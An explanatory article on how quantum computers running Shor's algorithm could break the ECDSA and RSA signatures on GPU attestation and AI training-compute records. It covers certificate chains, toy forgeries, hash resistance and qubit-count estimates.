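# Quantum computers and the long-term credibility of signed AI compute records

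## What a signed record of AI computing contains and what its signature proves

An attestation record is a stored, signed statement about a computing device's identity, firmware, configuration or use, made by the device or by a service that checks it. The chips that train large AI models can already sign such statements. At present, the statements mainly serve cloud customers who, before sending private data to a rented machine, want evidence that the hardware is genuine and that the cloud company's own staff cannot read the data. Researchers in AI governance think that if governments one day agree to limit the computing used in a training run, signed records from the chips could also help show who kept to the limit.

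Signed compute records would have to stay believable for a long time, but their signatures may not stay trustworthy that long. AI hardware today mostly uses classical signatures based on RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a large enough quantum computer would break. Someone with such a computer could write a false record, backdate it and sign it so that it passed every check. The damage would depend on what a signature proves and how much of a compute record relies on it.

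### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. SHA-384, a common choice in AI hardware, produces a 384-bit hash whether the input is a one-line message or a terabyte of model weights. Changing one character of the input changes the hash completely, and finding two inputs with the same hash should be infeasible. A company that hands over a file's hash today therefore cannot swap the file next year without creating a detectable mismatch.

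Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash alone does not identify an author, but a digital signature does. *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (Zain, Mähn and colleagues, 2025) follows the textbook definition, which consists of three algorithms. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching public key. Signing takes the signing key and a message and returns a signature. Verification takes the public key, the message and the signature, and returns true or false. It must return true for every signature made properly with the signing key.

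Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game. The attacker has the public key but not the private key, and may ask the owner to sign any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message the owner never signed. A scheme meets the standard goal, "existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack", if every attacker with realistic computing time has a negligible chance of winning. To claim that a particular scheme meets this goal, cryptographers must assume that some mathematical problem is too hard for the attacker to solve.

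Much AI hardware signs with a scheme called ECDSA, often on an elliptic curve named P-384. The curve comes with a fixed point G and a rule for adding points, under which n copies of G sum to zero, n being a prime number 384 bits long. The signing key is a secret number d between 1 and n − 1. The public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of G. To sign a message, the device hashes it, reads the hash as a number z, picks a fresh secret number k and computes two values:

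r = the horizontal coordinate of kG, mod n

s = (z + r·d) / k, mod n

The pair (r, s) is the signature. The verifier computes the point (z/s)G + (r/s)Q, again dividing mod n, and accepts if the point's horizontal coordinate, mod n, equals r. A valid signature passes because Q = dG, so the point equals ((z + r·d)/s)G, which is kG.

The signature is secure only if nobody can compute the private key d from the public key Q. Ordinary computers cannot do this for P-384 in any useful time, but a large quantum computer could. Checking a signature requires the public key, a hash and the two numbers that make up the signature. The check doesn't use a date, so it will give the same result in ten years as it does today.

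(ECDSA does fall short of a stronger goal, which Zain and colleagues use in their proofs and which also forbids making a second signature on a message already signed. If (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), and anyone can compute it. For a compute record this is harmless, since the statement stays the same.)

### How a GPU attests itself

The best public account of attestation on an AI chip covers NVIDIA's H100, the company's first GPU with full confidential computing. NVIDIA documents only part of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together much of the rest from patents, talks and experiments on a server with eight H100s. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) revises that account.

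*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes a 384-bit elliptic-curve private key, unique to each chip, that NVIDIA burns into the chip's fuses at the factory. NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private one. It also issues a certificate for the chip, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU. Outsiders cannot easily check that the other copies are gone, so anyone who relies on the chip's signature already trusts NVIDIA to have destroyed them.

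When the GPU starts, it loads its firmware in stages, and each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next before running it. These checks keep out unsigned code but not old firmware with known flaws, which also has a valid NVIDIA signature. So the GPU also measures what it loads by hashing the firmware and selected settings and keeping the hashes in protected storage. Hashing the whole state of the chip would be impractical, so NVIDIA had to choose which registers matter most.

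At each full reset, the GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. The key in the fuses signs a certificate for the attestation key. According to the 2025 version of the study, the GPU derives the attestation key from measurements of security fuses set at manufacture, but according to the 2026 version, it mixes the fused secret with measurements of the firmware. NVIDIA's public material also conflicts on which of two processors on the chip produces the report. Gu and colleagues conclude that this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

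The verifier, a program that decides whether to trust the GPU, generates a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce. The GPU has to include this nonce in its signed report. An operator cannot pass off a good report saved earlier as a new one, because the old report contains the old nonce.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with the hash of a component, and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. The attestation key signs the whole report.

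A signature by an unknown key is worth nothing, so the verifier has to connect the attestation key to NVIDIA. It does this through a certificate chain, a series of signed statements that links a device's public key to its manufacturer's root key. The H100's chain has five certificates:

- The attestation certificate contains the public attestation key, and the fused device key signs it.
- The device identity certificate contains the public device key, and NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs it.
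- The provisioner certificate and the model certificate connect that authority to the root.
- The root certificate signs itself.

A self-signed root certificate can't prove its own authenticity, so the verifier discards the copy that came with the driver and uses its own. This stops a tampered driver from supplying a complete false chain. The verifier then uses NVIDIA's online status service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Finally, it fetches NVIDIA's signed lists of the expected hashes for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

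NVIDIA runs a remote service that performs these checks and returns the result in a signed token. The token's signing certificate is valid for 24 hours, according to Nertney. Intel offers a service that checks its own processors, obtains NVIDIA's result for the GPUs, and puts both into one token signed by Intel (Intel 2026). According to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*, the procedure for attesting a single GPU is the same for the newer Blackwell chips as for the H100.

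An archive might hold the GPU's raw report, NVIDIA's token or Intel's token, and each depends on a different signing key. Someone who steals one chip's attestation key can sign false reports as that chip. Someone who steals the provisioning authority's key could do more, because they could certify GPUs that never existed. Since a forger can choose which signature in the chain to attack, the chain is only as secure as its weakest signature.

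Zain and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that an attacker who cannot forge signatures in the underlying scheme cannot forge remote attestations. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker can forge signatures. An attacker who has the attestation key can write any measurements and any nonce into a report and sign it, and the verifier will accept the signature.

### The algorithms in current hardware

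Confidential computing on an NVIDIA H100 GPU requires a CPU that can isolate a virtual machine from the rest of the server, using a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The CPU produces its own signed statements. Many servers also contain a TPM, a small security chip that records how the machine started. A full record of an AI system would probably include statements from several of these components.

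| Hardware | Signature on the device's statement | Certificates above it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 GPU | ECDSA with a 384-bit key | Elliptic-curve device key in the fuses |
| NVIDIA GB200 NVL switch system | ECDSA P-384 with SHA-384 | Chain up to an NVIDIA authority |
| Intel TDX | ECDSA P-256 with SHA-256 | ECDSA P-256 |
| AMD SEV-SNP | ECDSA P-384 with SHA-384 | RSA with 4096-bit keys |
| TPM 2.0 chips | Usually RSA with 2048-bit keys or ECDSA P-256 | Varies by maker |

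The switch system in the second row connects the GPUs in a rack. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists ECDSA P-384 for each of the system's attesting components, including its TPM, so P-384 is a reasonable example of what such hardware signs with. AMD's chip signs with an elliptic curve, while the company's own certificates use RSA, which depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Every entry in the table is a classical signature.

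Some of the certificates are valid for a very long time. In sample output that Intel published in June 2026 for a Blackwell GPU, the device's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, a date conventionally used to mean "never". The certificates for the lists of expected hashes expire in late 2027. A sample NVIDIA certificate in IETF's *nvidia endorsement distribution api*, for signing the expected hashes of a network card, has a P-384 key and is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039. Such expiry dates reflect administrative convenience, not a forecast of how long the cryptography will remain secure.

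### What the signature leaves open

A valid signature shows only that someone with the signing key signed these exact bytes. To conclude that the statement is true, a reader also needs grounds to believe that only the device has the key and that the device could report correctly, with trustworthy firmware and intact hardware.

The second step can fail even when the signature is valid. According to Nertney, the H100 is not designed to protect against sophisticated physical attacks. On the software side, Gu and colleagues found that the H100 encrypts the contents of commands passing between the driver and the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue pointers exposed. An attacker who controls the host machine could change the pointers to reorder, repeat or drop commands. An attestation report signed at start-up would not reveal such an attack. Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA.

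A signed record is also weak evidence of when it was made. The nonce shows the verifier who chose it that the record is fresh, but it is much weaker evidence for someone who opens the file ten years later and sees only a random-looking number. NVIDIA's remote service keeps each nonce in memory for only 24 hours, to catch reuse. A token may include the date the service issued it, but whoever holds the signing key sets that date. Likewise, the 24-hour certificate limits the damage from a stolen key only if a later reader can tell that the signature existed within those 24 hours.

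Present reports do not cover training, which is the largest gap for anyone who wants to verify a limit on it. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything a verified result contains. The current version has 31 entries per GPU, which cover the hardware model, a device identifier, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, the state of the certificates, and whether the measurements match. No entry counts operations, hours of use or training runs.

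More frequent attestation would not help much. As NVIDIA describes it, the handshake typically happens once, at start-up, and a GPU that passes could then spend the day training a model, answering chatbot queries or sitting idle. The H100's performance counters are the obvious starting point for measuring work done, but Nertney explains that the GPU switches them off in full confidential mode because they could leak information about the customer's workload. Developers can turn them back on in a special debugging mode. A compute record would need a trusted way to count work without exposing what the customer was doing, and the H100 was not designed to provide one.

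### From attestation to a compute record

To produce the missing log, a trusted program or device would have to count the operations in a run, record the totals at intervals and sign them. The program could run in the GPU's firmware, in a protected virtual machine next to the GPU, or on a separate monitoring device attached to the server.

A verifier would then rely on attestation to trust the log. Suppose the counting program runs in a protected virtual machine. The processor's attestation report includes a hash of the software in that machine, so a verifier can check that it is the agreed program. The report can also include a hash of a public key that the program has generated for signing its log. Trust in the operation count then depends on the program, trust in the program depends on the device key, and trust in the device key depends on the manufacturer's root key. Anyone else who obtains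 the device key can forge a report for a program that is not running, include a hash of their own public key, and sign any total they like, even if the real program counts perfectly.

Proposals for verifying AI agreements would use roughly this kind of evidence. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the best-known technical design. Under this design, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in memory, which an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how those weights were produced. Governments would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent approaches, including security features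 in the chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers.

Under both designs, a record could be disputed long after the computing is done. In Shavit's, the chip saves information during the run for an inspector to check later. A whistleblower may come forward only after leaving the company, perhaps years after the run. Old records may also be needed to check new models. If a rule counts all the computing that went into a model, and a developer in 2032 builds on weights from 2027, the new total includes the 2027 computing, and people will want to see the old record again.

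Neither proposal is designed around the threat of quantum attack. Shavit's three measures deal with hidden training runs, false accounts of training and untracked chips. The approach of Baker and colleagues would limit the damage, since a whistleblower's testimony does not depend on elliptic curves, but its signed records would be as exposed as any others. The omission is understandable because both designs are still on paper. Baker and colleagues point out that many of the technologies they describe have yet to be built or tested under attack, and no international AI agreement in force in December 2026 relies on signed compute records. If a treaty did rely on them, the choice of signature algorithm would affect how long its archived records remained credible.

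### An example: the March 2027 record

Suppose that several governments have agreed that no training run may use more than 10^25 operations. (The European Union's AI Act uses the same number as the threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.) In March 2027 a company finishes a run and files a record stating that it used 8×10^24 operations, four fifths of the limit.

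That is a plausible size. An H100-class GPU delivers perhaps 4×10^14 useful operations per second in training, so 10,000 of them would need about 23 days. A counting program in the data centre therefore adds up the logs of thousands of chips and signs the total.

The record contains:

- an identifier for the run and its start and end dates
- the total, 8×10^24 operations
- a hash of the final model weights
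- the attestation report for the counting program, with its nonce
- an ECDSA P-384 signature over all of this
- the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key

In 2027 an inspector can, besides reading the file, send the hardware a new nonce and get a new report, ask the manufacturer whether it has revoked any certificate, and visit the building to count the machines.

In 2038 another government alleges that the run really used 2×10^25 operations, twice the limit, and that the company wrote the record afterwards to cover it up. The company produces the file, and the hash of the weights matches, the certificates connect to the root, and the signature verifies. By then the company has probably scrapped the GPUs, so nobody can challenge them again, and the manufacturer's status service may no longer cover hardware that old. The accuser replies that by 2038 a quantum computer could have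 recovered the signing key from the public key printed in the certificate. If that is right, the valid signature no longer distinguishes a record that the counting program signed in March 2027 from one that somebody forged in 2038.

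## How a quantum computer would recover a signing key

The accuser in 2038 relies on an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. RSA keys are safe only while nobody can factor a large number into its two primes, and elliptic-curve keys only while nobody can work out d from Q = dG. Ordinary computers cannot do either at the key sizes in use. Shor found that both problems can be solved by finding how often a function repeats, which a quantum computer can do quickly. No quantum computer yet built is large enough to try this on a real key.

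### From factoring to a repeating pattern

An RSA public key contains a large number n, the product of two secret primes. (It has no connection with the n that counted points on the curve.) Take n = 33, and suppose an attacker doesn't know its factors. The attacker picks a number a that shares no factor with n, say 5, and raises it to higher and higher powers, keeping only the remainder after division by 33:

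5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20, 1, 5, 25, ...

The tenth power gives 1, and then the sequence starts again. The function 5^x mod 33 therefore has a period of 10.

The factors of 33 follow from the period. Dividing 5^10 by 33 leaves a remainder of 1, so 33 must divide 5^10 − 1, which equals (5^5 − 1)(5^5 + 1). In the list, 5^5 leaves a remainder of 23, so the two brackets leave 22 and 24. Their product, 528, is divisible by 33, but neither number is, so each must share a factor with 33. Euclid's method for greatest common divisors finds both factors: gcd(22, 33) = 11 and gcd(24, 33) = 3.

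Some choices of a fail, and the attacker then has to pick another. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, give the example of n = 77 and a = 15. The powers of 15 mod 77 return to 1 after five steps, and because five is odd, there is no halfway power to use. A choice also fails if the halfway power equals −1 mod n. In his full account, *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor shows that a random a works at least half the time when n is a product of two odd primes.

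A laptop can do all of this except find the period. With a 2048-bit n, the period can be hundreds of digits long, and nobody can list that many powers.

### How the quantum Fourier transform finds the period

A quantum computer stores data in qubits. Eleven qubits can hold a superposition of all 2,048 numbers from 0 to 2,047, with a complex number called an amplitude attached to each. Measuring the qubits returns just one of these numbers at random, with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude, so it is misleading to say that a quantum computer tries every answer at once. The advantage is that amplitudes can cancel or reinforce each other, as waves do, before the measurement.

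For n = 33, Shor calls for a register with between n² and 2n² possible values, and 2,048 fits. The machine then takes four steps:

1. It puts the first register into an equal superposition of every x from 0 to 2,047.
2. It computes 5^x mod 33 into a second register, for the whole superposition in one pass.
3. It applies the quantum Fourier transform to the first register.
4. It measures the first register.

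Step 2 gives 23 when x is 5, 15, 25 and so on, always 10 apart. Measuring at this point would return one of these values at random, and a single value gives no information about the spacing.

The Fourier transform reveals the spacing. It gives each possible output c an amplitude that is a sum of small arrows, one for each x in the series, with each arrow turned by the same angle from the one before. If c is close to a multiple of 2,048/10 = 204.8, the arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up. For other values of c, they point in many different directions and mostly cancel. Starting the series at 6 instead of 5 would turn every arrow by the same amount, which would not change the probabilities.

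The measurement might return 614. The attacker divides by 2,048, gets 0.2998, and looks for the closest fraction with a denominator below 33. That fraction is 3/10, and its denominator, 10, is the period. A classical method called continued fractions finds it quickly even when the numbers are enormous. A result of 410 would lead to 2/10, which reduces to 1/5 and so gives the wrong denominator. The attacker could then try small multiples of 5 or run the machine again. Wrong guesses do no harm because each guess is easy to check, in this case by testing whether 5^10 leaves a remainder of 1.

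Recent designs for attacking RSA use a variant of Shor's algorithm that needs fewer qubits but still uses a quantum Fourier transform to find a hidden repetition.

### A toy forgery

Suppose a device publishes the RSA public key n = 33, e = 3. Its secret exponent d is a number for which 3d has remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), where p and q are the prime factors of n. An attacker who has recovered the factors 3 and 11 computes 2 × 10 = 20 and finds that d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which has remainder 1 when divided by 20.

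The attacker now writes a false compute record. Let its hash be 2. The signature is the hash raised to the secret exponent:

2^7 mod 33 = 128 mod 33 = 29

A verifier who knows only the public key raises the signature to the power e:

29^3 mod 33 = 24,389 mod 33 = 2

The result matches the hash, so the verifier accepts the signature. The real device would also have produced 29 for this record, so nobody could tell from the signature whether the device or a forger made it. In practice, RSA signing first pads the hash to the length of n, but the padding procedure is public and a forger can follow it too.

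### The elliptic-curve version

Most of the AI hardware described earlier signs with elliptic curves, where n is again the number of points and the attacker wants to find d in Q = dG. This time the machine prepares two registers, u and v, and computes the point uG + vQ, which equals (u + dv)G because Q = dG. If v goes up by 1 and u goes down by d, the point stays the same, so the function repeats, and the size of the step in u is the signing key.

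A small example uses a curve with 11 points and a signing key d = 7. With u = 2 and v = 3, the sum u + dv is 23, which is 1 mod 11. With u = 6 and v = 4, the sum is 34, also 1 mod 11, so both inputs give the same point. They match because raising v by 1 adds 7 to the sum and lowering u by 7 cancels it (2 − 7 is −5, which is 6 mod 11). The machine applies the Fourier transform to both registers and measures a pair of numbers, the second of which is d times the first, mod 11. If the pair is (3, 10), the attacker divides 10 by 3 mod 11 and gets 7. On a real machine the registers do not match the size of the curve exactly, so the relation is approximate and an ordinary computer has to recover d from the measured values.

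Nearly all the work goes into computing uG + vQ. For a 256-bit curve, the registers have about 512 bits in total. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a design by Häner and colleagues that handles 16 of these bits at a time. For each group of 16, it picks one of 65,536 precomputed points and adds it to a running total. Covering all 512 bits this way would take 32 additions, but shortcuts at the beginning and end reduce the number to 28. These additions account for 99.3% of the run's Toffoli gates, the three-qubit operations that use most of the run's resources. One run has an estimated 86% chance of success, and three runs raise the chance of at least one success to 99.7%.

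There is little doubt that the algorithm works. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets out the attacks on RSA-2048 and the P-256 curve in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) contains a program, proved correct, that takes a P-256 public point and returns the secret number with a probability of at least 99%. It is still unclear when anyone will build a machine large and reliable enough to run the algorithm.

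An attacker who has d can sign a false record with the same ECDSA formulas as the device.

### Why the public key is enough

None of these steps involves the device, so the attack leaves no trace on it. The attacker needs only the public key and, for a curve, its published parameters. NVIDIA destroys every copy of a chip's private key held outside the chip, which is a good defence against theft but does not prevent this attack, because the attacker computes the private key from the public one. The attacker can then confirm the result in private by checking that dG equals Q.

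Certificates publish public keys, and a record that others can verify has to include its certificates or show where to find them. Many Bitcoin addresses, by contrast, show only a hash of the public key until the owner spends from them, as Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues explain in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026). Before then, a quantum attacker has no public key to work from. An attestation key loses that protection as soon as its certificate circulates.

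Withholding the certificate would not help much either. Anyone with one signature and the message it covers can solve the ECDSA verification equation for the public key Q, which usually leaves only two candidates.

A quantum computer's speed also matters less here than it does for Bitcoin, where a thief may have only minutes before a payment settles. A root key that stays in use for decades gives an attacker enough time to recover it even with a slow quantum computer.

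### Device keys, intermediate keys and root keys

Any key in the chain allows an unlimited number of false signatures. Its position determines how many devices the forger can impersonate.

| Key recovered | False records it permits | Keys to break for reports from 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | Any number, all from that chip | 10,000 |
| One chip's fused device key | Any number, all from that chip, with new attestation keys | 10,000 |
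| Provisioning authority's key | Any number, from real or invented chips under that authority | 1 |
| Manufacturer's root key | Any number, from any product whose chain ends at that root | 1 |

A single device key could be enough to forge the March 2027 record, in which one counting program signs the total. If the rules also required a signed log from each of 10,000 GPUs, an attacker could save a great deal of time by recovering one intermediate key instead of 10,000 device keys. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that their proposed machine would take about an hour per 256-bit curve key. At that rate, 10,000 device keys would take 14 months, and the H100's 384-bit keys would take longer. Andersen and Greplova (2026), in *Expert commentary*, describe a proposed atom-based machine that would need about ten days per key, or 274 years for all 10,000. Babbush and colleagues mention a way to recover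 nine keys in one run, which would still leave more than 1,100 runs.

The root key is normally the hardest to steal, because the manufacturer can keep it offline in a guarded vault while the device keys sit in customers' data centres. The vault doesn't stop a quantum attacker, who computes the private key from the public key. If the root and device keys use the same curve, recovering either one takes the same amount of computation, and the root key is far more useful to the attacker.

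A forgery is harder to detect if the attacker recovers a device key instead of breaking the root key. Breaking the root key doesn't reveal the keys below it. It only lets the attacker certify new ones, so a forged chain contains a public key that the factory never put into any chip. NVIDIA keeps the public key of each GPU it makes, so checking that list would expose the forgery, provided the list is trustworthy. A forgery signed with the recovered device key would pass this check. The root or provisioning key is the practical target for fabricating a whole cluster, but a careful forger would probably target the device key to fake one disputed record from a known machine.

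### Longer keys and the order in which they might fall

Longer keys, the usual defense against a stronger attacker, achieve little against Shor's algorithm because its work grows only roughly with the cube of the key's length. Roetteler, Naehrig and colleagues (2017), in *Quantum Resource Estimates for Computing Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, found that breaking P-384 takes 1.5 times as many qubits and 3.6 times as many Toffoli gates as breaking P-256. The best attack using an ordinary computer takes 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, times as much work for P-384 as for P-256.

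Lengthening RSA keys has a similar effect. Gidney (2025) estimates in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* that doubling the key to 4096 bits roughly doubles the qubits needed and multiplies the gates by six. At 8192 bits, the estimate is less than four times as many qubits as at 2048 and about 42 times as many gates. Longer keys might delay attacks by the first machines, but Roetteler and colleagues expect that keys long enough to stop the attack altogether would be highly impractical to use.

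Curve keys are short because ordinary attacks on curves are slow. A 256-bit curve key is about as hard for an ordinary computer to break as a 3072-bit RSA key, so designers saw no reason to make it longer. The resources needed for a quantum attack depend mainly on the length of the numbers, so the shorter curve key would be easier for a quantum computer to break than the RSA key.

In 2017, breaking elliptic-curve signatures looked easier than breaking RSA by every measure. Better factoring methods have since closed the gap in qubits, and both attacks now need very roughly the same number of error-corrected ones. But the curve attack is a much shorter calculation. Gidney's method needs about 6.5 billion Toffoli gates for RSA-2048, while the method of Babbush and colleagues needs 70 million for a 256-bit curve, around 1% as many. A shorter calculation has fewer chances to go wrong, so a less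 reliable machine can finish it. On the machine proposed by Pappalardo and colleagues, breaking the curve takes an hour and breaking RSA-2048 takes 3.14 days, although their curve attack uses somewhat more physical qubits. A machine short of qubits could therefore break RSA-2048 first, but reliability seems more likely to be the bottleneck, and in that case the curve will be broken first.

Most recent estimates concern Bitcoin's 256-bit curve, whose prime makes the arithmetic unusually simple. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, finds that circuits for an arbitrary 256-bit prime need about 1.5 times as many gates. Applying the 3.6-fold increase to his figure gives a rough estimate of around 300 million gates for P-384, a twentieth of the figure for RSA-2048. AMD's RSA-4096 certificates would be even harder to break, so on AMD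 processors the P-384 key that signs the reports is by far the easier target.

### Why hashes survive

Shor's algorithm works because a^x mod n and uG + vQ repeat in a regular way. Nobody has found any such pattern in SHA-256 or SHA-384, so a quantum attacker has to use general search methods, which give a much smaller speedup.

To replace an archived record with a different one that has the same hash, an attacker must find a second preimage, which would take an ordinary computer about 2^256 attempts for SHA-256. Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, begins with an equal superposition of all the candidates. Each step flips the sign of the matching candidate's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which makes the match slightly more likely to be measured. After about √N steps, where N is the number of candidates, a measurement will probably return the match. *On Finding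 Quantum Multi-collisions* (2018) notes that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list with substantially fewer queries.

For SHA-256 that means about 2^128 steps, one after another. At one microsecond per step, a very optimistic assumption, the search would take around 10^25 years. Using a million machines would shorten it only a thousandfold. *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks on SHA-2 and SHA-3* (2016) puts the total at about 2^166 basic operations, including error correction.

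Collisions are a different threat because the attacker may choose both inputs. A dishonest company could prepare an honest record and a false one with the same hash, file the first and produce the second years later. Finding a collision is easier than matching a hash that already exists, and for SHA-256 it takes an ordinary computer about 2^128 attempts. A quantum algorithm by Brassard, Høyer and Tapp needs only about 2^85 hash evaluations. It hashes a large set of inputs and stores the results, then uses Grover's search to find another input whose hash matches one of them.

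| Attack | SHA-256 | SHA-384 |
|---|---|---|
| Preimage, ordinary computer | 2^256 | 2^384 |
| Preimage, Grover's search | 2^128 | 2^192 |
| Collision, ordinary computer | 2^128 | 2^192 |
| Collision, quantum, with vast quantum memory | about 2^85 | 2^128 |
| Collision, quantum, with little quantum memory | about 2^102 | about 2^154 |

The figure of 2^85 is below the roughly 2^92 hashes a year that Bitcoin's miners were already computing in 2021, but the algorithm would also need something like 2^85 qubits to store its list, according to *Improved Quantum Multicollision-Finding Algorithm* (2018), which also describes the slower version that needs little quantum memory. *Time-Space Complexity of Quantum Search Algorithms in Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (2018) estimates that another approach, using 65,536 quantum machines with a total of 65 million qubits, would still have to perform about 2^128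 Toffoli gates in sequence. *Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* (2021) multiplies hardware cost by running time, a fairer measure than the number of hash evaluations, and concludes that by this measure no known quantum attack finds collisions more efficiently than ordinary computers do.

Physicists have also asked what the laws of thermodynamics would allow, and their answers differ. *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms* (2017) finds no quantum advantage in energy, memory or time. *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search* (2026) is more cautious. Under one set of assumptions, it calls for a hash of at least 415 bits, slightly longer than SHA-384, to match the collision resistance that SHA-256 has against ordinary computers. But this limit is for an idealised machine, and no existing design comes near it. Both hashes look safe against any quantum computer proposed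 so far, and SHA-384 is the better choice for a record that must last for decades.

The hash of the model weights in the March 2027 record would therefore still identify those weights in 2038. But a forger with the signing key could still change the record's operation count, hash the new text and sign the new hash. The original record's hash would expose the change only if someone else had kept a trustworthy copy of that hash.

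## When such a quantum computer might exist

Informed guesses about when a quantum computer will first run Shor's algorithm on a real key range from the early 2030s to never. The date depends on how large a machine the attack needs and how soon engineers can build one that size. The estimated size needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen about a thousandfold since 2012.

### Physical and logical qubits

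A physical qubit is a device such as a superconducting circuit or a single trapped atom, and every kind is prone to errors. The main estimates assume that about one operation in 1,000 goes wrong. An attack on RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, so it would fail almost at once on physical qubits without error correction.

Error correction stores one qubit's information across many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures certain combinations of them to find where an error has occurred without revealing the stored data, and an ordinary computer works out how to correct it. The group acts as a single, much more reliable logical qubit.

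In the surface code, the most thoroughly studied scheme, physical qubits sit on a square grid and interact only with their four nearest neighbours. A logical qubit is a patch d qubits wide, which takes about 2d² physical qubits, including those used for measurement. With one error per 1,000 operations, every two qubits of added width make the logical qubit about ten times more reliable.

Suppose an attack runs for a week on 1,400 logical qubits and checks for errors every microsecond. That gives almost 10^15 opportunities for a logical qubit to fail, and a single failure can ruin the result. Each logical qubit would therefore need a patch nearly 30 qubits wide, containing about 1,700 physical qubits, for a total of about 2.4 million.

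The surface code can't perform Toffoli gates directly, so the machine needs a separate, additional area to prepare "magic states", which it uses up as it runs. The number of Toffoli gates therefore affects the machine's size as well as its running time. Babbush and colleagues allow 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, most of it spent waiting for the control electronics to react to a measurement. At that rate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes.

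### From 20 million qubits to 10,000

In 2012 researchers expected an attack on RSA-2048 to take a billion qubits, according to *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026). *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lowered the estimate to 20 million. It assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits with links only between neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, an error check every microsecond and a control system that reacts in 10 microseconds. In 2025 Gidney kept all these assumptions and lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week.

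Much of the saving comes from replacing arithmetic on full 2048-bit numbers with approximate arithmetic on their remainders after division by thousands of small primes, which cuts the logical qubits from about 6,200 to 1,400. Gidney took this method from Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher and greatly reduced the number of gates it needs. He also packs idle logical qubits into a denser code, which avoids the 2.4 million qubits mentioned above, and makes magic states in less space.

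The smaller machine is also slower. Running twenty million qubits for eight hours takes 160 million qubit-hours, and running a million qubits for a week takes 168 million, so at those upper limits Gidney has mostly traded size for time. The extra time hardly matters to someone forging an old compute record.

Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, assume similar hardware for their attack on Bitcoin's 256-bit curve. The version with 70 million Toffoli gates needs at most 1,450 logical qubits, and another uses at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million gates. Either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits in 18 to 23 minutes. Litinski's design, previously the best by gate count, needed about 200 million gates and 9 million physical qubits.

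The Google team withheld its circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof that it has a circuit of the stated size that adds points correctly on 9,000 random inputs. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit. The proof is strong evidence for the gate and logical-qubit counts, but the figure of 500,000 physical qubits still depends on the hardware assumptions.

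Other groups estimate that far fewer qubits would be needed with different hardware. In *The Pinnacle Architecture*, Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, assuming the same error rate and timings as Gidney. Their error-correcting codes need fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, but the chip has to link qubits that are far apart. Babbush and colleagues object that each qubit would need ten connections, that the codes lack thorough simulations and efficient decoders, and that the attack would take nearly a month. They think a plain grid of half a million qubits is probably easier to build. Google makes grid chips, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the objections are specific and look serious.

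Atoms can make long-range links more easily because a machine can bring distant ones together. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), which comes at least partly from the Californian company Oratomic, puts the minimum at about 10,000 atoms. A machine with 26,000 atoms could break P-256 in a few days, while RSA-2048 would take 10 to 100 times longer.

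Basic operations on atomic machines take 100 to 1,000 times as long as on superconducting chips, and speeding up the attack would require many more qubits. Babbush and colleagues calculate that to break a Bitcoin key within nine minutes, a superconducting machine would have to set aside 25,000 qubits for making magic states, and an atomic machine would need 2.5 million.

The French company Alice & Bob builds "cat qubits", which suppress one of the two main kinds of error in hardware, so error correction mainly has to deal with the other. *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days* (Farkas, 2026) reports that the company's estimate of the number of cat qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen from 350,000 in 2023 to 22,593. The same design, by Pappalardo and colleagues, would break an elliptic-curve key in about an hour.

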